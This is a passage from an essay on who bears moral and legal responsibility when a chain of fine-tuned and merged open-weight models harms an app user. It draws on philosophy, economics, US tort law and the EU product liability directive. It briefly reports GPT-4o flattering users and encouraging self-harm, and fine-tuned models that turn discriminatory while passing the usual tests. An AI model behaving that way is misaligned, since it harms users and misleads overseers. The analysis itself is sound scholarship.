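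Kiener (2025) rejects the idea of a gap for a different reason, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Kiener means answerability, not blameworthiness, and thinks people can owe an answer for a harm they neither controlled nor foresaw. On this view, the careful makers must explain themselves to the user in hospital, so the user has plenty of people to turn to, though this is less comforting to someone who wants a person to resent.

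The main dispute is whether that wish points to anything missing. According to Oimann and Tollon (2024), the underlying question is whether resentment is fitting because people are responsible, or people are responsible because we are justified in taking such attitudes towards them. Someone who thinks responsibility comes first can find that nobody in the careful chain met the conditions for it, and treat the anger as understandable but mistaken, as it would be after an earthquake. Someone who starts from our attitudes has more reason to treat the anger as evidence that a person or company ought to answer for the harm.

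### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) would close the gap by changing what responsibility requires. If Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and the two together cause a third, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause the third. If we judge only by intentions, we will therefore find no one responsible for harms that come from combining harmless acts. Floridi thinks we should also ask whether the people affected are better or worse off, and then hold everyone who brought this about responsible, whatever they intended.

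The method borrows from the way programs train neural networks. After an error, the program works backwards through the network and adjusts the connections that produced it. Floridi proposes the same for people:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people or other agents that caused it.
3. Treat each of them as equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
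5. Repeat until the results are good enough.

The default has exceptions, which Floridi illustrates with two Dutch court cases. Dutch law let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three riders responsible when a third joined a pair, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. On the river Merwede, up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, because it was much harder for the others to correct the situation.

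In the careful chain, the Deployer is like a cyclist because it can switch the app off at once. The Tuner and the Merger can withdraw their files or add a warning, which protects new users but not anyone who has already downloaded the model. The Developer is closer to the first three boats because it cannot recall its weights. Unlike the boats, it published the weights so that others could build on them. It can still issue a warning or a better version. Floridi also suggests holding people responsible in proportion to their ability to avoid the outcome, which would separate the makers in much the same way.

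One objection is that the proposal is unfair to people who did nothing wrong. Floridi accepts that some cases are tragic and unfair. In other cases, his remedy is to tell everyone about the rule beforehand, so that they can take precautions and put pressure on one another, as cyclists in a group can. The purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish people. Floridi points out that we already blame chief executives and prime ministers for things they did not know about, and argues that spreading responsibility over everyone involved is less crude.

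This defence leaves it unclear whether Floridi is still talking about blame. We blame people partly to tell them that they fell short and to ask them to recognise it. If the careful Tuner and the careless Tuner receive the same blame, neither learns anything from it about how they behaved. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), a reply to Feinberg, Hannah Arendt wrote that a person can be liable for something they did not do, but cannot be guilty of it without taking part. Floridi's makers did take part, but without fault, and guilt seems equally out of place for them.

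Without blame, the proposal becomes a rule about who must repair a harm and guard against the next one, much like strict liability in law, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. This version is easier to defend, but it still has to work as prevention, and there the comparison with cyclists is weak. Each cyclist can see the third rider approaching and can complain or drop back, but the Tuner cannot put pressure on a Merger it has never heard of. If records are incomplete, it may be impossible to identify the network at all.

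Floridi acknowledges that the rule could make people too cautious, and that the most prudent would bear most of the burden. A hobbyist who becomes fully responsible for anything strangers build might stop publishing, while a reckless maker carries on. Floridi suggests also blaming individuals for reckless behaviour and adjusting incentives, which brings back the question of fault.

Hyungrae Noh of Pusan National University builds on ideas like Floridi's. According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, Noh argues that programmers, users and AI systems share a duty to correct harms that nobody anticipated. This duty makes sense for the human makers, but it is less clear what it would require of the companion app, which by Noh's account does not understand the moral meaning of what it does. In practice, somebody else has to switch it off, retrain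 it or warn its users.

### Sharing credit as well as blame

Good results raise the same question of who produced them. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, argue that a collective produces a picture or text made with AI, so it is misleading to look for a single creator. The collective may include the user, the developers, the people whose work served as training data and even the AI system, and each deserves credit according to the nature and significance of their contribution.

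They judge contributions partly by relevance, meaning how different the result would have been without each one. If Jo paints a picture while Jake hands over the brushes, the picture would have been the same without Jake. An assistant who suggested the composition has a stronger claim. They also consider control, meaning how reliably someone could have steered the result. A user who types "cat on a mat" and accepts whatever appears has little control, because the same request would give a different picture with a different random starting point. Someone who keeps revising the request until the picture is right has much more. Originality also counts, so a request for a cheese wheel shaped like Donald Trump scores higher than one for a cute dog.

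Khosrowi and colleagues do not count developers as co-creators of a particular picture, because developers usually have no direct part in producing it. Developers do have high-level control over what a system can do and tends to do, and are responsible for those general tendencies. Applied to model chains, this gives a fair way to match credit with blame. A developer who claims credit because models built on its weights write fluently in forty languages should also answer for general weaknesses, such as safeguards that disappear after a little harmless fine-tuning. A single answer in someone else's app, whether brilliant or terrible, does not automatically earn the developer credit or blame.

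A maker can accept credit for what it did well without accepting blame for every harm that follows, because blame requires that it fell short. The careful Tuner deserves credit for its checked health answers even though a fault in the merged model later hurt a user. But like the developers who publicise what others have built on their models, the Tuner cannot claim its part in the app when it succeeds and deny that part when it fails, so it owes an explanation when things go wrong.

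The money and copyright that come with credit are limited, unlike blame, so a larger share for one contributor usually leaves less for the others. This gives makers a reason to leave others off the record. The Merger listed only some of the parent models, which left the Deployer uninformed and also denied the Tuner credit for the model's health knowledge.

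## Duties to prevent and repair that do not depend on blame

Preventing further harm and helping people already harmed can both be urgent, and neither duty depends on finding someone to blame. Suppose all four makers took every reasonable precaution, and the companion app still told a user to stop taking a heart medicine. That user is now in hospital and needs help with the bill, and somebody has to keep the app from giving the next user the same advice.

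### How a duty can arise without a fault

In an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by sees a small child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by did not push the child in, but almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must wade in and help. Anyone who knows about a danger and can remove it with little sacrifice has a duty to do so. The Deployer is in that position as soon as it reads the first complaint, because it can quickly stop the app from discussing medicines.

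People also acquire duties by taking reasonable risks. If a storm breaks a farmer's well-kept fence and the cattle wander onto the road, the farmer has done nothing wrong but should still fetch them. A stranger driving past has less of a duty, because the cattle belong to someone else. A maker who chose to publish a model, and perhaps gains from it, likewise has a closer connection than a bystander to what the model does.

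The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argued in 2011 that forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility depend on each other. People can be to blame for failing in a duty, and having to answer for a past harm often creates a new duty to put it right.

The first complaint gives even a careful Deployer a duty to act, so the Deployer no longer has its excuse. Because some blame presupposes a duty in this way, we cannot always settle blame before assigning duties.

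### Who should repair the harm

The political philosopher David Miller calls the duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he gives six ways someone can be connected to a person who needs help. They apply to the two versions of the chain roughly as follows.

| Connection | Original chain | Careful chain |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility (being to blame) | Tuner, Merger and Deployer | Perhaps nobody |
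| Outcome responsibility (the result is fairly theirs, with or without blame) | Tuner, Merger and Deployer | Doubtful, since nobody foresaw the fault |
| Causal responsibility | All four | All four |
| Benefit | The Deployer, if the app earns money | The same |
| Capacity to help | Whoever controls the app or has the money | The same |
| Community | Loosely, the Deployer, whose customer was hurt | The same |

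Only the first two rows change when everyone is careful. The user in hospital therefore still has a claim on somebody, most plausibly the Deployer, which has some connection in nearly every row. Miller offers no formula for weighing the connections, so we have to judge which are strongest, and several people may have to share the duty if none stands out. This is imprecise, but Miller's main concern is that somebody should have a duty to help people in need.

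Miller also separates the person who must act at once from the person who should bear the burden in the end. A strong swimmer should pull out a drowning man even if someone else pushed him in, and the one who pushed him should be held responsible later. In the original chain, the Deployer could help pay the hospital bill immediately and then ask the Tuner to contribute.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that regulators use a similar mixture, allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI system would still bear primary responsibility. Like Miller's approach, this avoids holding a single maker responsible and excusing the rest.

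### Young's social connection model

Miller's approach starts with someone who needs help, whereas the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), starts with unjust conditions that many people maintain together, often without breaking any rule. Her main example is the clothing industry, where sweatshop workers earn very little in dangerous conditions, while factory owners, brands, retailers and shoppers can each say that they only follow normal practice.

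*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's ideas to AI and recounts how people can excuse themselves if responsibility means only individual liability. They can say that they did not know, that they were working for someone else, or that competition left them powerless. Makers of derivative models can often use all three excuses. Young would still hold wrongdoers liable, but would add that everyone whose actions help to maintain an injustice shares a duty to work together to change it.

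Young gives four grounds for deciding who should do how much.

- **Power.** People with more influence over the process should do more. Hugging Face could require makers to name a model's parents, and the developer of a popular base model could set an example that thousands of others follow. Neither is to blame for the advice about the heart medicine.
- **Privilege.** People who benefit, and could give up some of the benefit without hardship, have a stronger duty. In the clothing example these include well-off shoppers. Among model makers they include companies that build profitable products on weights they downloaded free of charge.
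- **Interest.** People who suffer from the conditions have a special interest in changing them and often understand them best. Young includes the garment workers themselves. Here this ground picks out the app's users, who can report bad answers.
- **Collective ability.** Groups that are already organised can act more easily than scattered individuals. Young has unions and church groups in mind, and model makers have online communities.

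Young does not accuse injured users of anything when she gives them a duty, though any such duty may seem harsh. Including them also has a practical purpose, because reformers who ignore the people they want to help often get things wrong. But users can report only the bad answers they recognise, and the user in hospital believed the advice.

It is also debatable whether Young's model fits the chain. Young is concerned with social processes that systematically disadvantage whole groups while others gain. A single dangerous answer is not such a process, but the habit of publishing models without naming their parent models or including warnings may be one, if the resulting faults mostly affect people who use an app because they cannot afford a doctor. If the faults affect everyone equally, they look more like poor quality control, and Miller's approach is more useful.

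*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model leads us to downplay guilt. Its example is the American voters who re-elected George W. Bush, which it treats as a vote to continue the Iraq war. Martha Nussbaum raised a related worry in the foreword to Young's last book, that people who are never to blame for neglecting their forward-looking duties can put them off forever. Van de Poel's account suggests an answer, since someone who has had a clear duty and a fair chance to act on it can be to blame for doing nothing.

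Buddeberg also draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a duty to discover problems, discuss them and make sure someone is assigned to solve them. This addresses a weakness of model chains, in which nobody has assigned anyone a role. But people can easily leave a shared duty to others, so it helps most when someone turns it into specific tasks.

### Volunteering to answer

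A maker can also take on responsibility voluntarily. In a 2022 paper, Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI by declaring, before or after the harm, that they will answer for it, much as someone can give permission by saying yes. Kiener rejects a stronger proposal by Champagne and Tonkens, under which a military commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

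The weaker version is more plausible. The careful Deployer can promise to explain what happened, pay for treatment and report what it changes, but it cannot make itself guilty of something that was not its fault. A declaration also does not change anyone else's blame. If a rich Developer volunteered to answer for everything built on its weights, the careless Tuner would still owe the user an apology.

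Volunteering leaves the user dependent on the makers' goodwill, so it works poorly as the only safeguard. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2012 that taking responsibility is sometimes morally required, as when a parent must answer for what a young child has done. The Deployer seems to be under such a requirement, because it invited people to treat its app as a friend. It would be strange for it to say it had no more to do with the bad advice than anyone else.

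### What each maker should do

If duties depend on knowledge, ability and connection to the danger, each maker should do what it is well placed to do, starting with its own work. The Developer should fine-tune copies of its model on faulty data before release and describe what goes wrong in more detail than a general warning would give. It should also give people an address for reporting faults and pass on what it learns.

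The Tuner should test the model on subjects other than health, since bad medical examples can also damage its financial advice. It should describe how it checked its data. The Merger should test the merged model, because good results for both parents do not guarantee good results for the merge. It should also name both parents and repeat their warnings. The Deployer should test the app as people will use it, including in long conversations, and give users an easy way to complain.

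A Deployer that receives a complaint may be the first to see a fault that also affects every other model built on the Tuner's. If it tells only its own users, users of those other models remain at risk, so it should tell the Merger, who should tell the Tuner. The Tuner then needs to warn anyone who used its model. Withdrawing the file is not enough, because the Merger's weights already contain half of the Tuner's change and will keep it.

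*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why an organisation using a system often does not learn of the system's risks. Suppliers keep the risks confidential for commercial reasons, they do not know they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when several suppliers' work is combined. A duty to warn directly addresses the first problem. Testing helps with the other two if someone tests the finished product.

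Publishing the weights makes some of these duties harder to carry out, but few become impossible.

| Duty | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Test outside the tuned task | Still possible, by the maker or anyone else |
| Name the parents | Still possible, and a maker can correct an incomplete list at any time |
| Report faults upstream | Still possible if the parents are known |
| Warn downstream | Partly possible, because a notice may miss people who downloaded the model earlier |
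| Withdraw a bad model | Partly possible, because removal prevents new downloads from that page but leaves existing copies |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, which had over 3 million downloads a month. Taking a model down can still make it much harder to get, so a maker should not leave a dangerous file online just because old copies exist.

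The Deployer is the only one in the chain who can switch off its app and contact users who have already received the bad advice.

### How makers see these duties

Engineers who build AI systems often recognise the possible harms but think someone else should deal with them. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how each part works inside. Modularity lets programmers build very large systems, but it also encourages them to think that anything outside their own part is not their responsibility.

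The attitude varied with a person's place in the chain. An engineer near the top compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, one of which a customer then uses as a gun barrel, and added, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another engineer, who built translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, did not expect anyone to check the output for bias, and believed "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down, a technical lead at a company making virtual-reality services for defence clients was relieved that managers stood between the engineers and the customers.

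Widder and Nafus do not think these people were making excuses, and describe the translation engineer as almost apologetic. The interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, but they show how it can seem reasonable to the people who hold it. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains in fact lack modularity. Merging is a good example, because the person who merges the models cannot remove the Tuner's part and replace it.

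The engineers interviewed also had reasons for caring about distant harms, including their company's reputation and sympathy for users. In a later summary, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, Widder (2023) suggests three ways forward. People could say more clearly who must do which ethical task, improve communication between the makers, or look for ways of working that do not depend on modular chains. Listing each maker's duties is an example of the first approach, and fault reports are an example of the second.

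Hobbyists see things differently. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026, *Policy or Community?*) interviewed 19 people in the United States who build and publish image generators, most of whom also have other occupations. All of them started from existing models, so they resemble the Tuner and the Merger more than the engineers do. Some already carried out a duty on the list unasked. One had come across harmful models while remixing other people's work, and now tested models before using them to avoid exposing her own audience to the same material.

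Twelve of the 19 creators agreed that websites must ban models capable of serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure that their own models were safe. They did not know what was in the models they started from, and felt that a model was "out of control" after release. One creator had found pornographic images that someone had made with his model against his wishes. These creators did not deny having duties, but they lacked the information and tools to carry them out. They could fairly be required to run reasonable tests and state what they had not tested, but not to guarantee a model's safety.

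Naming parent models is a harder case. Many creators wanted credit from people who used their models, partly to attract a larger audience. They were much less certain how much credit they owed the makers of the models they had built on, and one pointed out that the models on a popular site are all derived from others. Their documentation usually covered permitted uses and credit but included little about training. Seventeen of the 19 creators relied on communities, often private chat groups, where members tested one another's models and found errors. But the groups' rules mainly protected members' work from copying, and at least one group did not strictly enforce rules against explicitly harmful models unless a member was affected. Young's ground of collective ability therefore applies to groups that could do a great deal for safety but have mostly organised for another purpose.

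### Whether preventing misuse gives companies too much power

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh warns that "with great responsibility comes great power". If we hold a company answerable for what its customers do, it has to find out what they are doing, judge it and turn some of them away. Without such responsibility, many companies avoid this because it costs money, leads to mistakes and accusations of discrimination, and drives customers to competitors. An expectation that companies will police their customers weakens these restraints. Competitors come under the same pressure, and a company that wrongly rejects someone can say that the public asked it to be strict. Companies also hire staff whose jobs depend on policing and who may look for more of it to do. Volokh thinks moral pressure can have these effects even without a law.

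Some American courts have refused to impose such duties for this reason. In Castaneda v. Olsher, a tenant of a mobile-home park was injured in a gang shooting and argued that the landlord should not have rented to gang members. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because it feared that a duty to refuse them would lead landlords to turn away families because of their ethnicity, clothes or teenage children.

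Volokh adds that a duty of reasonable care grows as surveillance becomes cheaper. American employers once had no duty to check recruits' criminal records nationwide, because the checks cost too much. Now that checks are cheap, an employer who skips them may look negligent, and people with old convictions find it harder to get work. AI will probably make it much cheaper to investigate customers too.

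A developer with a duty to prevent all misuse would have good reason to keep its weights private, ask customers for identification and read their conversations. Rules about who may use a model can also affect people they are not aimed at. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

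Volokh does not think the objection is decisive, and accepts narrow, clear rules such as the ban on bars serving drunk customers. Most duties in the chain are narrower still. Testing one's own model, naming its parents and publishing a warning give a maker no power over anyone. Volokh's objection is much stronger against monitoring users. To find the people who received the bad advice, the Deployer would have to search private conversations with an artificial friend. It could search only for the name of the medicine and delete the results afterwards, which would be far less intrusive than having staff read everything.

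Removing models also gives a website power over their makers. One creator Kang and colleagues interviewed makes joke images of footballers and feared that a rule against depicting real people would treat humour as abuse. A website that removes dangerous models should therefore explain the danger and let the maker respond.

### Whether duties downstream make upstream makers careless

The Deployer controls the finished product, but giving it all the duties can make that product less safe, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows using game theory. Laufer's Fast Company article compares this approach to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while requiring nothing of their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

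In the simplest version of their model, an upstream company makes a general-purpose model with safety level x. A downstream company then adapts it and raises the safety to y. Extra safety becomes more expensive the more of it a company adds, and a safer product earns more money, which the two companies share. With every cost and revenue factor set to 1 and the revenue split equally:

upstream profit = ½y − x²

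downstream profit = ½y − (y − x)²

Without any rule, each company adds safety until the next bit costs more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The product reaches 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream company to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the two companies were already achieving. The upstream company can do nothing at all, because the downstream company will still make a tiny profit by doing all the work. Following the formulas with the equal split gives these results:

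| Rule | Upstream effort | Downstream effort | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Upstream must reach 0.50 and downstream 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the paper's analysis of the 0.49 rule, the companies renegotiate their shares once they know about the rule. The product again ends at 0.49, the upstream company takes about 88% of the revenue, and the downstream company makes no profit.

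Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs rise in this way. Their proof also limits the objection, because a downstream requirement cannot backfire if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway. The 0.60 rule makes the product safer, but the downstream company does nearly all the work for no profit.

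Requirements on both companies work much better in the example, doubling the product's safety and raising each company's profit. A simple promise would not have achieved this, because once the upstream company had done its part, the downstream company would have earned more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the agreed 0.50. A rule lets each company invest knowing that the other must too.

The economic model fits a company that sells access to its AI model and shares in its customers' revenue. It fits the invented chain less well, because the Developer gives its weights away. If we set the upstream share of the revenue to zero in the formulas, the upstream company adds no safety even without a rule, so a rule for the Deployer cannot make it do less. Real developers who publish their weights do train them for safety, so they must have reasons that the economic model omits, such as reputation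 or conscience. The economic model also represents safety as a single number that either company can raise, but a Deployer's filter cannot fully replace good safety training.

Moral duties differ from fines, and a conscientious Developer would keep testing even though the Deployer has to test as well. But people can treat someone else's duty as permission to relax. The engineer who left the client to deal with bias in the translations had already relaxed in this way, though no rule gave the client that duty.

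## Legal causation and liability for modified products

The makers may apologize to the user in hospital or offer some help, but the user cannot count on either. Private law lets people claim compensation from one another, so the user could demand payment. A court would then have to decide which of the four makers must pay, under rules that lawmakers in Europe and the United States are still changing.

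### What the user would have to prove

The user could bring a negligence claim or a strict product liability claim. For negligence, the user has to prove that a maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. For strict liability, the user has to prove that a defective product caused the injury, and even a careful maker can lose.

Both claims require a factual cause, which means that the carelessness or the defect must really have contributed to the injury. Courts usually apply the but-for test and fall back on something like the NESS test when several causes were each enough. An American claimant normally has to show only that the link is more likely than not. The rates in the invented table can help with this. Suppose the app gives 20 dangerous answers per hundred questions and would have given 8 with a filter. The filter would then have prevented at least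 12 of every 20 dangerous answers, so there is at least a 60% chance that it would have prevented this one. The general rule is:

chance that a step made the difference ≥ (rate with the step − rate without it) / rate with the step

The result is (20 − 4) / 20, or 80%, for the Merger's step and 100% for the Tuner's. The calculation assumes that the user's question was typical of the test questions. A record of the conversation would be better evidence, because an expert could test whether a filter blocks the actual answer.

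In a negligence claim, the user must show that the careless act itself caused the injury. Averaging the two models was not careless, but leaving one of them off the list probably was. The user would therefore have to prove that the Deployer would have tested the app on medical questions, or kept the filter on, if the Merger had published a full list, which would be hard. In a product claim, the user only has to show that the merged model's tendency to give dangerous answers caused the injury.

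American courts also require proximate cause, which limits how far liability extends. Roughly, careless people are liable only for the kinds of harm that made their conduct careless. Unchecked health answers are dangerous because someone may follow them and fall ill, which is what happened. If lightning had struck the user on the way into the hospital, the Tuner's answers would have been a factual cause of the burns, since the user would otherwise have been at home, but not a proximate cause. Proximate cause matters for the Developer only if the Developer was careless, for example because it never checked how easily fine-tuning could damage its model. Dangerous answers from a fine-tuned copy are the kind of harm such a check is meant to prevent.

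### Later changes and component parts

An earlier maker can also argue that someone's later act was a superseding cause, which ends the earlier maker's liability even though its conduct remains a factual cause. This rule resembles the moral argument that a person's free choice absolves everyone who acted earlier, but it is narrower. American courts look mainly at whether the later act was foreseeable, and ordinary carelessness usually is, so the missing filter probably would not end the Tuner's liability. The Tuner would have a much better case if the Deployer had secretly instructed the app to harm its users.

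Under the traditional American rule for product claims, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change, although states differ over changes that the maker could foresee. Before the Developer's model reached the user, three other makers had retrained it, averaged it and put it in an app. The user could reply that the Developer published the weights so that people would change them. The rule helps the Tuner less, because the errors it introduced survived every later change.

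The component parts doctrine protects American companies that supply a sound part for someone else's product. The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the product's design and this made the product unsafe. A firm that sells good steel chain is not liable when a playground company builds a dangerous swing with it, but may be if its engineers helped design the swing. The Developer resembles the chain seller, because its model gave no dangerous answers and the Developer had no role in the app. The Tuner and the Merger can't easily use the doctrine, because the Tuner's model already gave 2 dangerous answers in a hundred and the Merger's gave 8.

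The doctrine works best when an investigator can remove and examine a part, which nobody can do with the Tuner's half of a merge. It is also unclear whether American law treats weights as a product. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains that courts have reached inconsistent results on software and AI models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, lists open-source release among the limits on the scope of products liability.

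### One bill and several makers

Suppose the user's losses are €30,000 and a court holds the Tuner, the Merger and the Deployer liable. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can then claim contributions from the other two. Suppose also that the judge divides the final cost in proportion to the three makers' Shapley values, although a real judge would probably consider fault as well. The liability rule matters when some of the makers cannot pay. In the last two rows, the Tuner is bankrupt and nobody can trace the Merger.

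| Situation | Tuner pays | Merger pays | Deployer pays | User bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €14,000 | €9,500 | €6,500 | €0 |
| Two cannot, with joint and several liability | €0 | €0 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Two cannot, and each owes only its own share | €0 | €0 | €6,500 | €23,500 |

In the second row the Deployer pays more than four times its share. Many American states have restricted the rule because it can have this effect on someone who contributed little.

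### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that first go on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. The original text set the start a day later, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. A directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country will have one in time. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

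Article 4 of the European Union directive includes software in the definition of a product. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, whether downloaded or used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so an e-book with the same bad advice about heart medicine would fall outside the directive. The Deployer seems to have only a weak argument that its app also merely supplied information, because the app composed the advice for this user while it was running, and the preamble refers to damage that software causes "through its execution". Weights are a harder case because the preamble doesn't mention them and they do nothing until another program runs them.

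A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable uses. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, and the preamble rules out escaping liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A notice that the artificial friend is not a doctor would therefore do little to protect the Deployer from liability.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give someone a claim under it. The user in hospital has a claim, but a job applicant whom a fine-tuned model treated unfairly would have to rely on other laws. This gap is significant because some narrowly fine-tuned models became more discriminatory while appearing normal on the usual test.

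### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. To decide whether a change is substantial, a court looks first to product safety rules. If those set no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
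2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The preamble is looser and treats a change as substantial if it alters the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety rules or its risk profile. Where the two differ, the article is binding.

The Tuner turned a general model into a health model and raised the rate of dangerous answers from 0 to 2 in a hundred, so it meets the second condition. It meets the first only if the Developer's risk assessment did not cover people who fine-tune the model for health advice. If the assessment did cover them, the change was foreseen, and the Tuner is not a manufacturer under this rule. It seems odd that the Developer's thoroughness would help the Tuner. The Tuner might still be liable, because Article 4 also counts anyone who develops a product as a manufacturer, and because the Tuner's model became part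 of another product.

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" raises a second difficulty, because the directive's definition of control includes cases in which the manufacturer authorises or consents to a modification. Licences for open weights commonly permit anyone to change the model. If such a licence counts as consent, the Developer could be liable for what strangers do to its model, and could not defend itself by showing that the defect arose later.

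The preamble partly supports the Developer, since it states that a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a service or component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But this passage concerns additions to a product, whereas fine-tuning changes the product itself, and a licence that expressly permits changes does more than fail to prohibit them. The Developer could reply that holding it responsible for every copy would make the rule on modifiers almost useless for open models, because people who change them nearly always have permission. That reply seems persuasive, but no court has been able to consider it because the rules are not yet in force.

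### Defences and shared liability

Article 11 lists the defences, and the maker that relies on one has to prove it. Four of them matter most to the chain.

| Defence | Who might use it | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The defect probably did not exist when the maker released the product | Developer | Well, unless a court regards easily damaged safeguards as a defect |
| The defect is in a part that the modifier did not change | Tuner, Merger | Badly, because fine-tuning and merging usually change weights throughout the model |
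| The defect in the finished product comes from its design, or from instructions that its manufacturer gave the component maker | Tuner, Merger | Partly, because the missing filter made things worse but both models were already unsafe |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time | Any maker | Badly, because a few dozen health questions would probably have exposed it |

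The defence about unchanged parts suits a machine with a new motor better than a language model, because even an adapter can change how the whole model behaves. A court could instead excuse a modifier who proves that the original model already gave the same dangerous answers. The modifier could show this by testing the model with the same questions before and after fine-tuning. The hypothetical Tuner could not use this defence, because the Developer's model gave no dangerous answers.

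Under the preamble, the last defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the particular maker knew. Once that knowledge is enough to reveal a fault, no maker can use ignorance as a legal excuse, although a hobbyist may be morally excused for longer than a health company. In the careful version of the chain, a test with long conversations would have revealed the fault, so the defence would probably fail and the careful Deployer would have to pay without being to blame. Governments may also remove this defence for some kinds of product.

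The directive normally requires the user to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the user has presented a plausible case, however, the court can order the makers to hand over relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if they fail to do so. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the user needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a user who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove the link.

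Under Article 13, a maker whose defective product caused the damage owes the user the same amount even if a third party's act or omission also contributed. The Tuner therefore cannot pay less because the Deployer left the filter off, nor can the Deployer because the Tuner's answers were wrong. Either can still argue that its own product was not defective or did not cause the harm. A court may reduce the award if the user was at fault, but the Deployer should have expected that a user might stop taking a medicine on a trusted app's advice.

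Makers of defective components are liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Two or more liable makers are jointly and severally liable, and whoever pays can seek contribution from the others under national law. A licence that disclaims all liability does not affect the injured user's claim. However, a firm that builds a small company's software into its product can agree with that company not to seek contribution from it. If the Tuner were such a company, the Deployer could have to pay all the compensation because it had agreed not to recover any from the Tuner.

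### Models given away for free

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. According to the preamble, putting such software in an open repository is not commercial in itself, but charging for it or collecting users' personal data for most purposes is. If the Tuner and the Merger are hobbyists, they are not liable under the directive. The Deployer is liable for defects in their work because it built that work into a commercial product.

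This gives the deployer a good reason to test free models before using them. It also means that a reckless hobbyist can escape liability that a careful business would face. The user can still sue the hobbyist for negligence, because the directive leaves such claims to national law.

It is unclear which open models qualify for the exemption. The directive's preamble describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on. Gemma's licence restricts how people may use the models, and many other makers keep their training data private, so a court might decide that such models are not open source under the directive.

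The directive also covers products that a business supplies for free, so it may apply to companies that publish model weights at no charge. Its preamble mentions products given away in a sponsoring campaign. A company that releases weights to attract customers to its paid services could well be acting commercially, whereas a student who shares an adapter on a hobby site probably is not.

### What legislators and courts have done so far

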